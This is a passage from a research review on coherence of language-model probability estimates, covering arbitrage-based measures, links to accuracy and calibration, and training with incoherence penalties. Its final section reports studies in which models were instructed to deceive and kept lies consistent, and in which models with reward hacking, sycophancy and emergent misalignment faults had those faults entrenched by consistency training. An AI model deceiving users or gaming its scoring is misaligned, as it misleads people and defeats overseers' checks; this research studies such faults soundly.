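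Irrelevant remarks had the opposite effect, in some cases raising the arbitrage profit about tenfold. One was "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and another mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Anchoring, the tendency of a number to pull later estimates towards it, would explain this. Suppose a model would normally give 0.5 to a rise and 0.5 to no rise, and the remark pulls each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7. The probabilities of the claim and its negation then both increase to 0.52, which raises the profit from 0 to 0.02.

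Questions with more logical links also produced more incoherence. In one comparison, the researchers kept the number of questions about two stocks fixed but chose some sets so that four joint probabilities had to add up to the probability of an outcome for one stock. For example, stock B must land in one of four ranges, so the chances that stock A falls sharply and B lands in each range must add up to the chance that A falls sharply. These sets raised the profit by about 0.001, and similar sets linking two days raised it by 0.002. GPT-OSS-120B's score was therefore low partly because the questions were simple.

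### Are more coherent models more accurate?

The 15 models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by Brier score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by arbitrage profit (the rank correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical orders).

The models may have differed in skill more than their narrow range of Brier scores suggests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a forecaster that always gives the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). That would average about 0.205 over the 14 events if daily returns were normally distributed, while a forecaster that always said 50% would score 0.25. Luck dominates next-day returns, so even an excellent forecaster can't get far below 0.2. Luck also makes accuracy hard to measure. The difference in arbitrage profits was statistically significant for 101 of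 the 105 pairs of models, but the difference in Brier scores was significant for only 32.

This correlation across models does not establish that coherence can substitute for accuracy, because a stronger model may be better at both without either causing the other. Memory could also contribute to the correlation, since some of the models may have trained on data from the test period, and a model that remembered the outcomes would be both coherent and accurate. But memory can't have contributed much, because the best score was close to what base rates alone would give.

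An earlier benchmark, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), found a less reliable connection between incoherence and error. It tested 2024 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, on ten rules of probability. It then compared their violations with their Brier scores on two sets of real questions, one from prediction markets and one generated for the benchmark from news articles. A positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

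| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, times probability of B given A, equals probability of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two claims and their conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A question and its paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| A question and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On the news questions, forecasters that were more consistent about negation were somewhat less accurate. One reason could be that some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that gives 50% for every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks. It fails the first check in the table, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 rather than 0.5. The model that Chandak and colleagues trained on news events also got worse at negation as it became a better forecaster.

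A model that follows one rule may still break another. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never rated a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts when tested in English. But on 29% of the dose-response items, its probabilities moved the wrong way as the dose changed. These failures may reflect ignorance rather than incoherence, because the dose-response test usually depends on causal facts as well as the axioms.

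Newer forecasting systems are still incoherent. In more than half of the pairs, o1-mini violated the negation rule at least as much as credences of 0.5 and 0.6 would. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on questions published between May and July 2026. The squared gap between 1 and the sum of its credences in a claim and its negation averaged 0.047, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.22.

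### Does incoherence mark the wrong answers of a single model?

A user with one model needs to know which of its answers to distrust, and a ranking of models doesn't show that. In October, Potash (2026, *Latent Coherence*) tested seven recent models to see whether incoherence reveals which answers are wrong. He generated most of the questions from known probabilities and built the rest from fictional claims with sources of known reliability, so every question had an exact right answer.

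In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from their track records how far to trust them. The chance that a particular newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. By the law of total probability, the overall chance of closure must be

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

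The model answered each part in a separate session. Potash compared its direct answer about the closure with the probability implied by its other answers. He measured the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which gives more weight to small differences near 0 and 1. A direct answer of 0.4 and an implied probability of 0.307 would give a gap of 0.41. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

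| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Rank correlation of gap and error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 6,700 |
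| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap is what remains after removing the effect of wording. Potash asked some questions in three ways, such as "What is the probability that…" and "How likely is it that…". A gap of 0.3 under every wording would suggest a real conflict between the model's judgments, while gaps of 0.3, −0.3 and 0 would suggest an unstable model with no lasting conflict. Averaging over three wordings still leaves a third of the wording variance, so he subtracted that remainder. The persistent gap is a root mean square, so a few items with large gaps can push it above the average gap, as happened with DeepSeek.

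Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's comes mostly from wording. Asking each model several times and averaging its answers would therefore reduce GLM's gap, but Gemini's conflicts would remain. Potash found clear evidence of persistent incoherence in Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and, at a low level, GPT-6.1 Sol. The conflicts mostly went in different directions on different items, so no fixed correction could remove them.

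All seven models did well on items that only required a calculation from stated numbers. The largest gaps came from items that described reliability only in words and combined several claims. On those items, Haiku's average gap was 0.80 and Gemini's was 0.64.

### How much of the link with error is automatic?

Within every model, answers with larger gaps tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because the gap is the error of the direct answer minus the error of the answer implied by the parts. If the gap is 1, at least one of those errors must be 0.5 or more in size.

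The automatic part can be large. If e and f were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the size of the gap and the size of e would have a rank correlation of about 0.37. The correlations Potash found are all higher, though Haiku's only barely. The true baseline may be lower, because two answers from the same model probably share some mistakes, and shared mistakes cancel out in the gap. So there may well be a further link, perhaps because hard questions produce both errors and conflicts, but we can't tell from the study how strong it is.

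The automatic part is still useful to a user because it holds whatever the cause of the conflict. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was at most 0.1. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 had only two and four gaps above 0.5, respectively, so their ratios are unreliable.

A small gap was much less informative. When the gap was small, the direct answers were still off by 0.21 to 0.41 on average, which is 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Some of that error reflects how a model turns words such as "usually" into numbers.

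Models were not more coherent when they reasoned longer. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, but they differ from the others in many ways. Comparing different wordings of the same question within one model is a better test because it keeps the difficulty fixed. Wordings that led to more reasoning produced neither larger nor smaller gaps. Potash didn't ask models to check their answers against each other, so extra reasoning spent on that could still help.

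### Which answer is wrong?

Sometimes the conflict directly reveals the mistake. One of Potash's items is to estimate, from records for 300 batteries, how likely a battery would be to keep most of its capacity if technicians charged it slowly. An older production line made 54% of the batteries, and 79.1% of its slowly charged ones kept most of their capacity. A newer line made the other 46%, and its rate was 38.6%. Weighting each line's rate by its share of the batteries gives the right answer, 0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605.

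DeepSeek answered 0.6735 to the main question, even though it got every part right and could have calculated the correct answer from those parts. Its answer is the success rate among the batteries that technicians actually charged slowly, most of which came from the older line.

In other cases, using the answer implied by the parts makes things worse. When the gap was above 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini, but only 38% for DeepSeek and 28% for Haiku. A user who doesn't know which pattern a model follows can tell from a large gap that something is wrong, but not which answer to trust.

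*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) found an even sharper contrast in September between Jev and Laya, two systems that return probabilities for a list of options instead of text. Each system sorted customer requests into 150 types, either directly or by way of ten broad categories. For both systems, the two methods often gave different answers. Using the broad categories cut Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1% but raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%.

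One of Jev's failures shows how an apparent conflict can come from the wording of the question. Asked directly about a request for help with an electricity bill, Jev correctly gave "pay bill" a probability of 1. Asked for the broad category, it chose "utility", which is a reasonable reading of the word, but the dataset files bill payments under "banking", so this choice implied a probability of 0 for "pay bill". Jev had interpreted the request correctly, and penalizing the conflict could have made its correct answer worse.

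Resolving a conflict between forecasts well takes evidence beyond the probabilities themselves. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model on past outcomes to reconcile GPT-5.1's related forecasts after reading the reasoning behind each one. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was 2.7%, about the same as from moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set.

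### Can calibration improve while incoherence stays?

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) argues that calibration and coherence are largely separate. According to its summary, common ways of improving calibration leave violations of the probability rules unchanged.

Their detailed results, mostly from models of 2024 and 2025, are more mixed. Under one rule they tested, confidence in a two-step answer should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second, given the first. Telling Llama-3-8B to think step by step reduced its calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 and its average violation of this rule from 0.244 to 0.144. But a version of Llama-3.1-70B with extra training on human feedback had a lower calibration error than the original (0.325 against 0.365) and violated the rule by 15% more. Better calibration can therefore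 come with either more coherence or less, so a good calibration score doesn't establish coherence.

The study found that a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters was less confident on a logically easier question than on the harder version 31% of the time. In smaller tests of five other models, the rate ranged from 14% to 40%. A harder question might be "Where was the director of this film born?", and the easier version would name the director. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence.

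This figure probably overstates the incoherence. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to Smith being the director and nearly 100% to Smith having been born in Leeds. It will answer the harder question with "Leeds" at high confidence. If the director is really Jones, about whom the model has little information, its confidence will drop when the easier question names Jones. The model was wrong about the film, but its credences are coherent, because the easier question gave it new information.

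Chance also causes reversals. If the true rates of agreement were 0.80 on the harder question and 0.85 on the easier one, the harder question would still show higher agreement about 27% of the time with 16 answers to each. When Matta and colleagues asked the same model to state its confidence, the rate of reversals fell to 4.9%, but mainly because the model reported near-certainty about everything.

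Whether a model's credences in a claim and its negation add up to more or less than 1 can depend on how they are measured. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B, a model from August 2026, about 480 such pairs. Measured by token probabilities, the two credences added up to 0.74 on average, and the model rejected both the claim and its negation in 196 pairs. Measured by the probabilities the model stated, they added up to 1.05 on average. A developer who penalised incoherence on one measure might therefore not reduce it on the other.

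### What a user can learn without knowing the answers

Correct probabilities are always coherent, so an incoherent set must contain an error. A user who gets 0.7 for a claim and, in another session, 0.6 for its negation knows that at least one number is off by 0.15 or more, and has good reason to check the evidence before acting on either. Incoherence also reveals errors in forecasts of events that nobody can check yet. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about daily returns two, five and ten years ahead, the average profit was 0.007 to 0.008, roughly four times the average for next-day returns.

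Coherence tests can also reveal a systematic bias. Li and colleagues gave Jev questions with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied, and asked about each label separately. The probabilities should average one third, whichever labels are correct. Jev's averaged 0.380, which is too high by nearly 5 percentage points. The researchers found this calibration error without knowing any of the correct answers.

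A low incoherence score is much weaker evidence than a high one, since a model that answers one third to every such question passes all of these tests. Ranking models by coherence is safer, but only if they all answer the same questions in the same form, because a remark about a phone battery in the prompt can affect the score as much as the choice of model. Andrews and Sarkar haven't shown that their ranking would hold if the prompt changed.

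## What penalising incoherence does to accuracy and calibration

An incoherent set of credences must contain an error, so training a model to be coherent could make it more accurate. It could also leave the model with errors that agree with one another. The most direct evidence comes from Daniel Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, which reports experiments from September 2026 on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, small by current standards. Before each run he recorded his success criteria in his own dated files rather than an outside registry. In the smallest model, penalising incoherence removed nearly all the incoherence between claims and their negations, but the model reliably stayed accurate only when training also rewarded true answers about the penalised claims.

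### Looking for incoherence to remove

Dragonevskiy first measured three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and another small model, SmolLM3, on 600 groups of related claims. He had decided to abandon the project if every model's median arbitrage profit was below 0.05, and the highest median was 0.024.

He accepted that result but looked for exceptions and found two. The models were often incoherent about a claim and its negation, and about the same claim in two question formats, one in Russian with yes-or-no answers and one in English with true-or-false answers. For such pairs, the arbitrage profit is half the mismatch. The smallest model's average profit across the two formats was 0.15, so its two credences in the same claim differed by about 0.3 on average. He set new criteria for the training experiments, which targeted these two exceptions.

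### The penalty without a truth term

In the first training experiment, Dragonevskiy trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in two ways, with four runs of each. He trained one version only to answer questions about real-world facts. He trained the other on the same facts but added a penalty equal to the arbitrage profit on pairs of claims, with a weight λ of 1. The penalty did not depend on whether those claims were true. He then tested both versions on new claims.

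| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrage profit, claim and negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Arbitrage profit, same claim in two formats (mean) | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.4% |

In the facts-only column, the model became much more accurate but its incoherence about negations rose, which is evidence against the view that coherence follows from accuracy. A bettor could make a profit of 0.331 from a model that gives a probability of about 0.83 to both a claim and its negation. The model tested was small and trained briefly on a narrow set of facts, so larger models with broader training may behave differently.

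The penalty almost eliminated this incoherence, but accuracy fell on average. In two of the four runs, accuracy on chains of comparisons fell to the level of guessing. In another, the model answered 85.5% of the fact questions and 97.5% of the chain questions correctly, about as well as the facts-only models.

Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In one, every credence was stuck at 0.5. In the other, credences were extreme and consistent with one another but no longer related to the truth. Both states are coherent, so the penalty is as low for them as it is for credences that are both coherent and accurate.

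A calibration test would detect only one of the two kinds of collapse. If half the claims are true, a model that always answers 0.5 has no calibration error, while one that is certain of every answer and right half the time has an error of 0.5. Dragonevskiy measured accuracy and coherence in these experiments, but not calibration error.

### Adding a truth term

The second experiment added a Brier term for every penalised claim whose truth was known. If p is the credence in a true claim and q the credence in its negation, the extra loss for the pair was

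λ|p + q − 1|/2 + 0.5[(1 − p)² + q²].

The Brier term is 0 for credences of 1 and 0, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5, and 1 for 0 and 1, so neither kind of collapse is now as good as the right answer. Claims about fictional things had no Brier term, since 0.5 is an honest answer to them.

Dragonevskiy also lowered λ to 0.3, made ten runs, and kept the version from each run that did best on separate validation questions. The median profit on negations fell to 0.0015, against 0.282 for facts-only training. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, against 83.2%, and accuracy on chains was 91.4%, against 94.0%. Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. Of the other two, one got clearly worse and one had 84% accuracy on chains, just below the required 85%.

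These accuracy differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 3 percentage points on facts. The experiment is good evidence that combining an incoherence penalty with a truth term need not reduce accuracy, but only weak evidence that it improves accuracy.

After the first experiment, Dragonevskiy added the Brier term, lowered the weight λ, and began choosing the best version of each run. Four further runs with λ back at 1 also kept their accuracy, so the lower weight doesn't explain why accuracy didn't collapse. But this selection could also have filtered out some failures, and Dragonevskiy didn't try it with the penalty alone.

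### Which term did the work?

A later experiment trained the same model with the Brier term but no penalty.

| Arbitrage profit | Facts only | With Brier term | With Brier term and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation (median) | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Same claim in two formats (mean) | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The Brier term alone removed more than half of the incoherence about negations, which makes sense because it pulls the true statement in each pair towards 1 and the false one towards 0. Only the penalty narrowed the gap between formats. The Brier term left that gap unchanged, although it gave both versions of a question the same target.

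So rewarding the truth produced only some of the coherence, and the penalty added agreement between formats, which the truth term did not. It is unclear whether that agreement made answers more accurate, because comparing the full method with facts-only training mixes the effects of the two terms. The same problem affects a replication with Phi-3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different family. In that replication, the full method reduced the average profit on negations from 0.221 to 0.076 and raised accuracy on facts from 77.6% to 82.2%.

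Dragonevskiy also replaced the exact penalty with a small neural network trained to find profitable bets. Half of the available bets were decoys, built on false claims about how two statements were related. The network learned to put 75% of its stakes on genuine bets, and training against it made the Qwen model about as coherent as the exact penalty had. But accuracy on chains of comparisons was only 73.5%, roughly the same as before any training. A developer who wants to penalise incoherence in ordinary text, where nobody has listed the logical relations, would need something like this network and would have to solve the accuracy problem.

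### Failures in a larger model

The method was less reliable for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The median profit on negations fell from 0.118 to 0, and the profit across formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030. But one of the four runs collapsed, with 51.3% accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. Dragonevskiy had copied the settings from the smaller model. When he halved the weight of the penalty, or raised the weight of the Brier term from 0.5 to 0.8, none of the runs collapsed. This suggests that the method needs tuning for each model size, but he made only two runs with each setting, too few to show how reliable the tuned version is.

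A more general problem appeared when he went back to the original measurements, from before any training. The 7-billion-parameter model had a median arbitrage profit of only 0.0001, and he wanted to know how confident its answers were. He scored each credence p by

1 − H(p)/H(0.5), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The score is 0 for a credence of 0.5 and 1 for complete certainty. For every type of claim, at least 90% of the model's credences scored 0.70 or more, meaning they were above about 0.95 or below about 0.05. The test included claims about fictional things, where near-certainty is hard to justify.

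Extreme confidence makes most coherence tests easy to pass. A model that answers "yes" to everything with a credence of 1 gives 1 to A, 1 to B and 1 to "A and B", which is coherent, and it gives the same answer to every rewording. Of the tests in this study, only the one on negations would reliably catch such a model. So part of the apparent improvement in coherence from the smallest Qwen model to the largest was a rise in confidence. SmolLM3 behaved more sensibly, and its answers were much more confident about real things than about fictional ones.

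A coherence penalty does nothing about this kind of overconfidence, which only a score that depends on the truth can correct.

### Repairing answers without training

Dragonevskiy also tried projection, which moves a model's answers to the nearest coherent credences after it has given them. He applied it to the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to 206 pairs of questions about real things. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of differently worded questions about the same claim.

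The second result is consistent with the accuracy theorem. The theorem guarantees that projection improves the Brier score whatever is true, but accuracy here means the share of answers on the right side of 0.5. Suppose a model gives a false claim 0.9 in one wording and 0.3 in another. Projection moves both to 0.6. The summed Brier score improves from 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 to 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, yet the model had one right answer before and now has none. If the credences had been 0.6 and 0.1, projection would have moved both to 0.35 and turned a wrong answer right. When the credences for two wordings fall on opposite sides of 0.5, projection moves both to the side of the more extreme one, so it improves this accuracy only if the more extreme answers are usually correct.

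A tendency to say "yes" could explain why negations went better. Suppose a model's evidence supports a credence s in a claim, but it adds a bias b to every answer. It gives s + b to the claim and 1 − s + b to the negation. Projection averages the first number with 1 minus the second:

[(s + b) + (s − b)]/2 = s.

The bias b cancels exactly when a claim is paired with its negation. It remains when two wordings of the same claim are averaged, because both answers are s + b. A model that says "yes" to both a claim and its negation is right exactly half the time, which is close to the 52.7% that Dragonevskiy measured before the repair.

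Projection can also make calibration worse while it improves the Brier score. Suppose half of a large set of claims are true, and a model gives each claim a credence of 0.8 or 0.2 in each of two wordings. In either wording, 80% of the claims given 0.8 are true, as are 20% of those given 0.2, so the model is perfectly calibrated. If its mistakes in the two wordings are independent, a claim that gets 0.8 both times is true 94% of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68), but its projected credence is still 0.8. The average Brier score improves from 0.16 to about 0.13, but the model becomes underconfident. Real models probably make many of the same mistakes in both wordings, which would make the effect smaller.

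Repairing incoherence did not help in a more realistic forecasting test either. Paleka and colleagues' ArbitrageForecaster takes a model's forecast, generates logically related questions, and adjusts the forecasts to make them more consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules the system was built to follow, but not on other rules, and they were no more accurate. The theorem allows this because it guarantees only a better total score across the questions, not a better answer to the original one.

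### Training on a model's own conclusions

Several groups have tried to improve models by having them work out the consequences of what they already believe. In an early example, *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, write claims and then statements that followed from or contradicted each one. They labelled each claim and its related statements true or false, choosing the most probable set of labels that contained no contradiction, and then trained the model on those labels.

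Suppose the model gives 0.6 to "penguins live at the North Pole" and only 0.2 to a consequence of it, "polar bears hunt penguins in the wild". If we treat the consequence as certain to follow, there are three consistent ways to label the pair:

- both true, with a weight of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- both false, with a weight of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
- only the consequence true, with a weight of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

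The method labels both claims false, although the model initially rated the first as probably true. This can correct a mistake when the model's judgements about a claim's consequences are more accurate than its judgement of the claim itself.

In Akyürek and colleagues' experiments, accuracy at judging factual claims rose from 71.7% to 83.5% with no outside information. On 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, the model called both claims true 19.2% of the time, down from 34.4%. But the logical step may explain little of the improvement. Training only on the original claims that the model already considered likely, without any consequences, gave 80.0% accuracy and reduced the contradictory pairs to 20.4%. The difference between 80.0% and 83.5% is within the variation between runs. Accuracy fell to 77.5% in a fairer test of the logical step, which kept all the generated statements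 but skipped the check for contradictions. Akyürek and colleagues did not measure calibration.

Betz and Richardson studied the same idea in 2023 under tighter control. They trained 60 small models on texts by simulated authors with different beliefs about the order of 200 objects. Each author was consistent, but some of the trained models broke more than 15% of the rules of the form "if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c". Each model then generated new texts starting from its strongest beliefs and was trained on those to which it assigned the highest probability. The training data also included four sentences from the original texts for every ten the model had generated. Most measures of coherence improved, though credences in a claim and its negation already added up to 1 before this self-training. The study measured coherence and logical consistency but did not measure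 calibration.

An earlier experiment of this type, *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, found that the models' beliefs became more informative as they became more coherent. This rules out a collapse to 0.5, which would have made the beliefs less informative, but not the other kind of collapse, in which a model becomes confident and wrong.

### Beliefs that drift when a model repeats itself

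Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured calibration as well as coherence in *From Drift to Coherence*. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible, and recorded its probabilities for the next answer at each step.

A coherent model's probabilities may move after each answer, but they shouldn't move in a predictable direction. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7. If it answers A, its probability for A next time rises to 0.8, and if it gives another answer, the probability falls to 0.3. Before it answers, the expected next probability is

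0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65.

This is lower than 0.7, so the model's first probability doesn't match the average of its later answers. If the lower value were 0.467 instead of 0.3, the average would be 0.7 and there would be no drift. Probability theorists call a sequence with no expected drift a martingale.

Llama-3.1-8B drifted over roughly its first five answers and then stabilised. Kim and colleagues tried adding a few sample answers to the prompt, drawn from the model's usual responses to the question. They also tried a form of consistency training that teaches the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones. Both methods reduced drift, and combining them reduced it most.

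This table compares the original model, asked once in the usual way, with the trained model given five sample answers.

| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TinyMMLU) | 61.2% → 62.2% | 0.246 → 0.157 | 0.563 → 0.512 |
| School science (AI2-ARC) | 80.5% → 80.5% | 0.125 → 0.085 | 0.298 → 0.287 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 78.0% → 77.0% | 0.107 → 0.067 | 0.345 → 0.330 |

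Calibration improved on all three tests while accuracy barely changed. This is the best evidence that training for a kind of coherence can go together with better calibration. But the training doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the sample answers also helped. On general knowledge, the model given five sample answers without the training had a calibration error of 0.128, lower than the trained model's 0.157, even though the trained model drifted less. Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing drift does not steadily improve calibration.

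The sample answers may help by giving the model evidence of its own uncertainty. If three of the five samples are A and two are B, near-certainty about A is hard to justify. Because this evidence comes from variation in the model's answers, it would be missing if the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

### Reconciling people's probabilities

Researchers have tested projection on people for longer than on language models, and it often makes people's judgments more accurate. Mandel and colleagues asked 50 British intelligence analysts to judge how likely a fictional detainee was to belong to each of four tribes, given statistics about each tribe. The four probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.77 among analysts who used a standard method for weighing hypotheses and 1.54 among the others.

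Projection reduced the average gap between the analysts' judgments and the answers from a simple application of Bayes' rule from 0.23 to 0.15. But when Mandel and colleagues applied projection to random numbers, the average error fell by about the same proportion, from 0.33 to 0.21. Four probabilities that add up to far more than 1 are too high on average, so lowering them helps even if they contain no information. The projected judgments were only about 0.03 better than the same numbers shuffled among the tribes. A large gain from projection therefore doesn't mean the original judgments reflected much knowledge. This study, too, measured error rather than calibration.

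Incoherence can also be used to decide whose judgment to trust. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, adjusted each person's probabilities to make them coherent, then gave more weight to people whose answers had needed less adjustment. This improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average. Mandel and colleagues used the weight e^(−5d), where d is the distance from a person's answers to the nearest coherent ones. An analyst who gives a probability of 0.5 to each of four tribes is 0.5 away from the nearest coherent answer, 0.25 for each, and so gets about 8% of the weight of a coherent colleague.

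People often say 50% when they mean that they don't know, and this method discounts those answers. It works only because there are more than two options. Someone who didn't know and gave 0.5 to both a claim and its negation would still get full weight. Dragonevskiy's penalty used pairs, so it also fails to catch these answers.

More coherent people seem to make more accurate judgments, at least in some settings. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* compared poker experts with amateurs and novices. The experts were more coherent and more accurate, and within each group the more coherent people also tended to be more accurate. The researchers measured coherence and accuracy on separate questions, so the mathematical link between the two can't explain the result. They propose that some people draw more mental samples than others before estimating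 a probability, which would improve both.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed six experiments and found limits to weighting people's judgements by their coherence. A person's coherence on one task was a poor predictor of their accuracy on another, and relying too heavily on the most coherent people sometimes reduced accuracy. Weighting also helped less when the question format made coherence trivially easy, because then even people who knew little could give coherent answers. Penalising incoherence in training could likewise teach a model to answer coherently about things it knows little about, so users could no longer use incoherence to identify the questions it understands least.

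## Whether consistency training makes models more honest

An honest model reports its own best estimate. (The Scientist AI proposal instead calls a predictor honest if its answers approach the correct probabilities.) Consistency training can only compare a model's reports with one another, because it has no direct access to the model's best estimate. It can therefore make a model more honest only if dishonest reports are harder to make consistent than honest ones.

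### Are lies harder to keep consistent?

Suppose a car dealer privately gives an engine a 40% chance of lasting the year but tells a buyer 90%. The buyer asks about the timing belt, and the dealer admits it has a 30% chance of snapping, which would ruin the engine. The engine's chance of lasting can then be at most 70%, so the dealer's answers expose the lie. To hide it, the dealer has to lie about the belt too, and then about the service record that shows the belt's age.

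How hard it is to lie coherently depends on the method. A liar who reverses every answer passes any test that compares a claim with its negation. But if A is true and B is false, this liar denies A and affirms "A and B", which is incoherent. A more careful liar chooses a false story and answers every question as if it were true. This passes every coherence test, because any story that could be true is coherent. Ten independent claims allow 1,024 such stories, only one of which is true.

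Logic alone therefore can't expose a careful liar, and the argument works only against liars with limited memory or skill. *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025) gives some evidence on how skilled language models are at lying. The researchers told models to deceive, either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and then asked a follow-up question.

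| Model and place of the instruction | Deceptive first answers | Share followed by a consistent deceptive answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, user's message | 244 | 71% |
| o1, system prompt | 383 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 309 | 64% |
| o1-preview, user's message | 178 | 28% |
| Gemini, user's message | 544 | 4% |

Gemini rarely gave two consistent deceptive answers because it usually stopped deceiving at the second question. When models did deceive again, their second answer was consistent with the first 59 to 88% of the time. One follow-up question is an easy test, but the models are also old, and more capable ones can probably keep a lie consistent over more questions.

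A penalty for inconsistency would also give a model practice at this. Training can remove a contradiction by correcting the lie or by changing the true answers around it. The penalty works against occasional lies but reinforces habitual ones. Suppose a model's best estimate for a claim is 0.4, and a developer asks about it in ten wordings. If the model reports 0.4 nine times and 0.9 once, the nearest consistent answer by the Brier score is the average, 0.45. If it reports 0.9 nine times and 0.4 once, the nearest consistent answer is 0.85.

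Another argument for coherence is that when a model's answers don't fit together, they leave out information the model has. For example, a model might describe a person's writing style and then, given only that description, write something quite unlike the original. The description must have left out something the model could have used. Similarly, DeepSeek V4-Pro got the battery question wrong even though its answers to the parts implied the correct figure.

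Reconciling such answers could make a model more informative, but the model may have answered sincerely each time without ever putting the parts together. In that case, reconciling them improves its reasoning rather than its honesty. The penalty could also make the model less informative by changing DeepSeek's correct answers about the parts to fit its wrong answer about the whole.

### Seven methods and four kinds of misbehaviour

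If consistency training reinforces whatever a model does most reliably, its effect should depend on how stable the model's bad habits are. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on models with known faults. They trained seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, into 108 versions that each had one of four faults:

- **Reward hacking:** the model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, for instance by writing code that only works on the test cases.
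- **Emergent misalignment:** the model misbehaves broadly after training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as risky financial advice.
- **Sycophancy:** the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. In training it saw only users who were right, and learned to agree with them.
- **Spurious correlations:** the model relies on a misleading cue when it rates restaurant reviews, such as whether a review mentions "ambiance".

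They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Five generate answers for the model to train on, and the other two compare the responses it gives to each prompt in a pair.

| Method | What the model learns to reproduce |
|---|---|
| Self-confidence | The most probable of three sampled answers |
| Diverse decoding | The answer that a separate ranking model prefers, out of several produced in different ways |
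| Multi-view consistency | Answers that agree across formats, such as plain text and step-by-step reasoning |
| Self-refinement | Its own revision of its first draft |
| Self-rewarding | Its own answer, together with the score it gave that answer |
| Bias-augmented training | Its answer to a neutral prompt, when the prompt also contains a biasing cue |
| Activation training | Its internal state on a neutral prompt, when the prompt also contains a biasing cue |

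The next table shows how often misbehaviour fell across more than 600 runs, and the average percentage-point change in its rate, for the last two methods.

| Fault | Runs in which it fell, all methods | Bias-augmented training | Activation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
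| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

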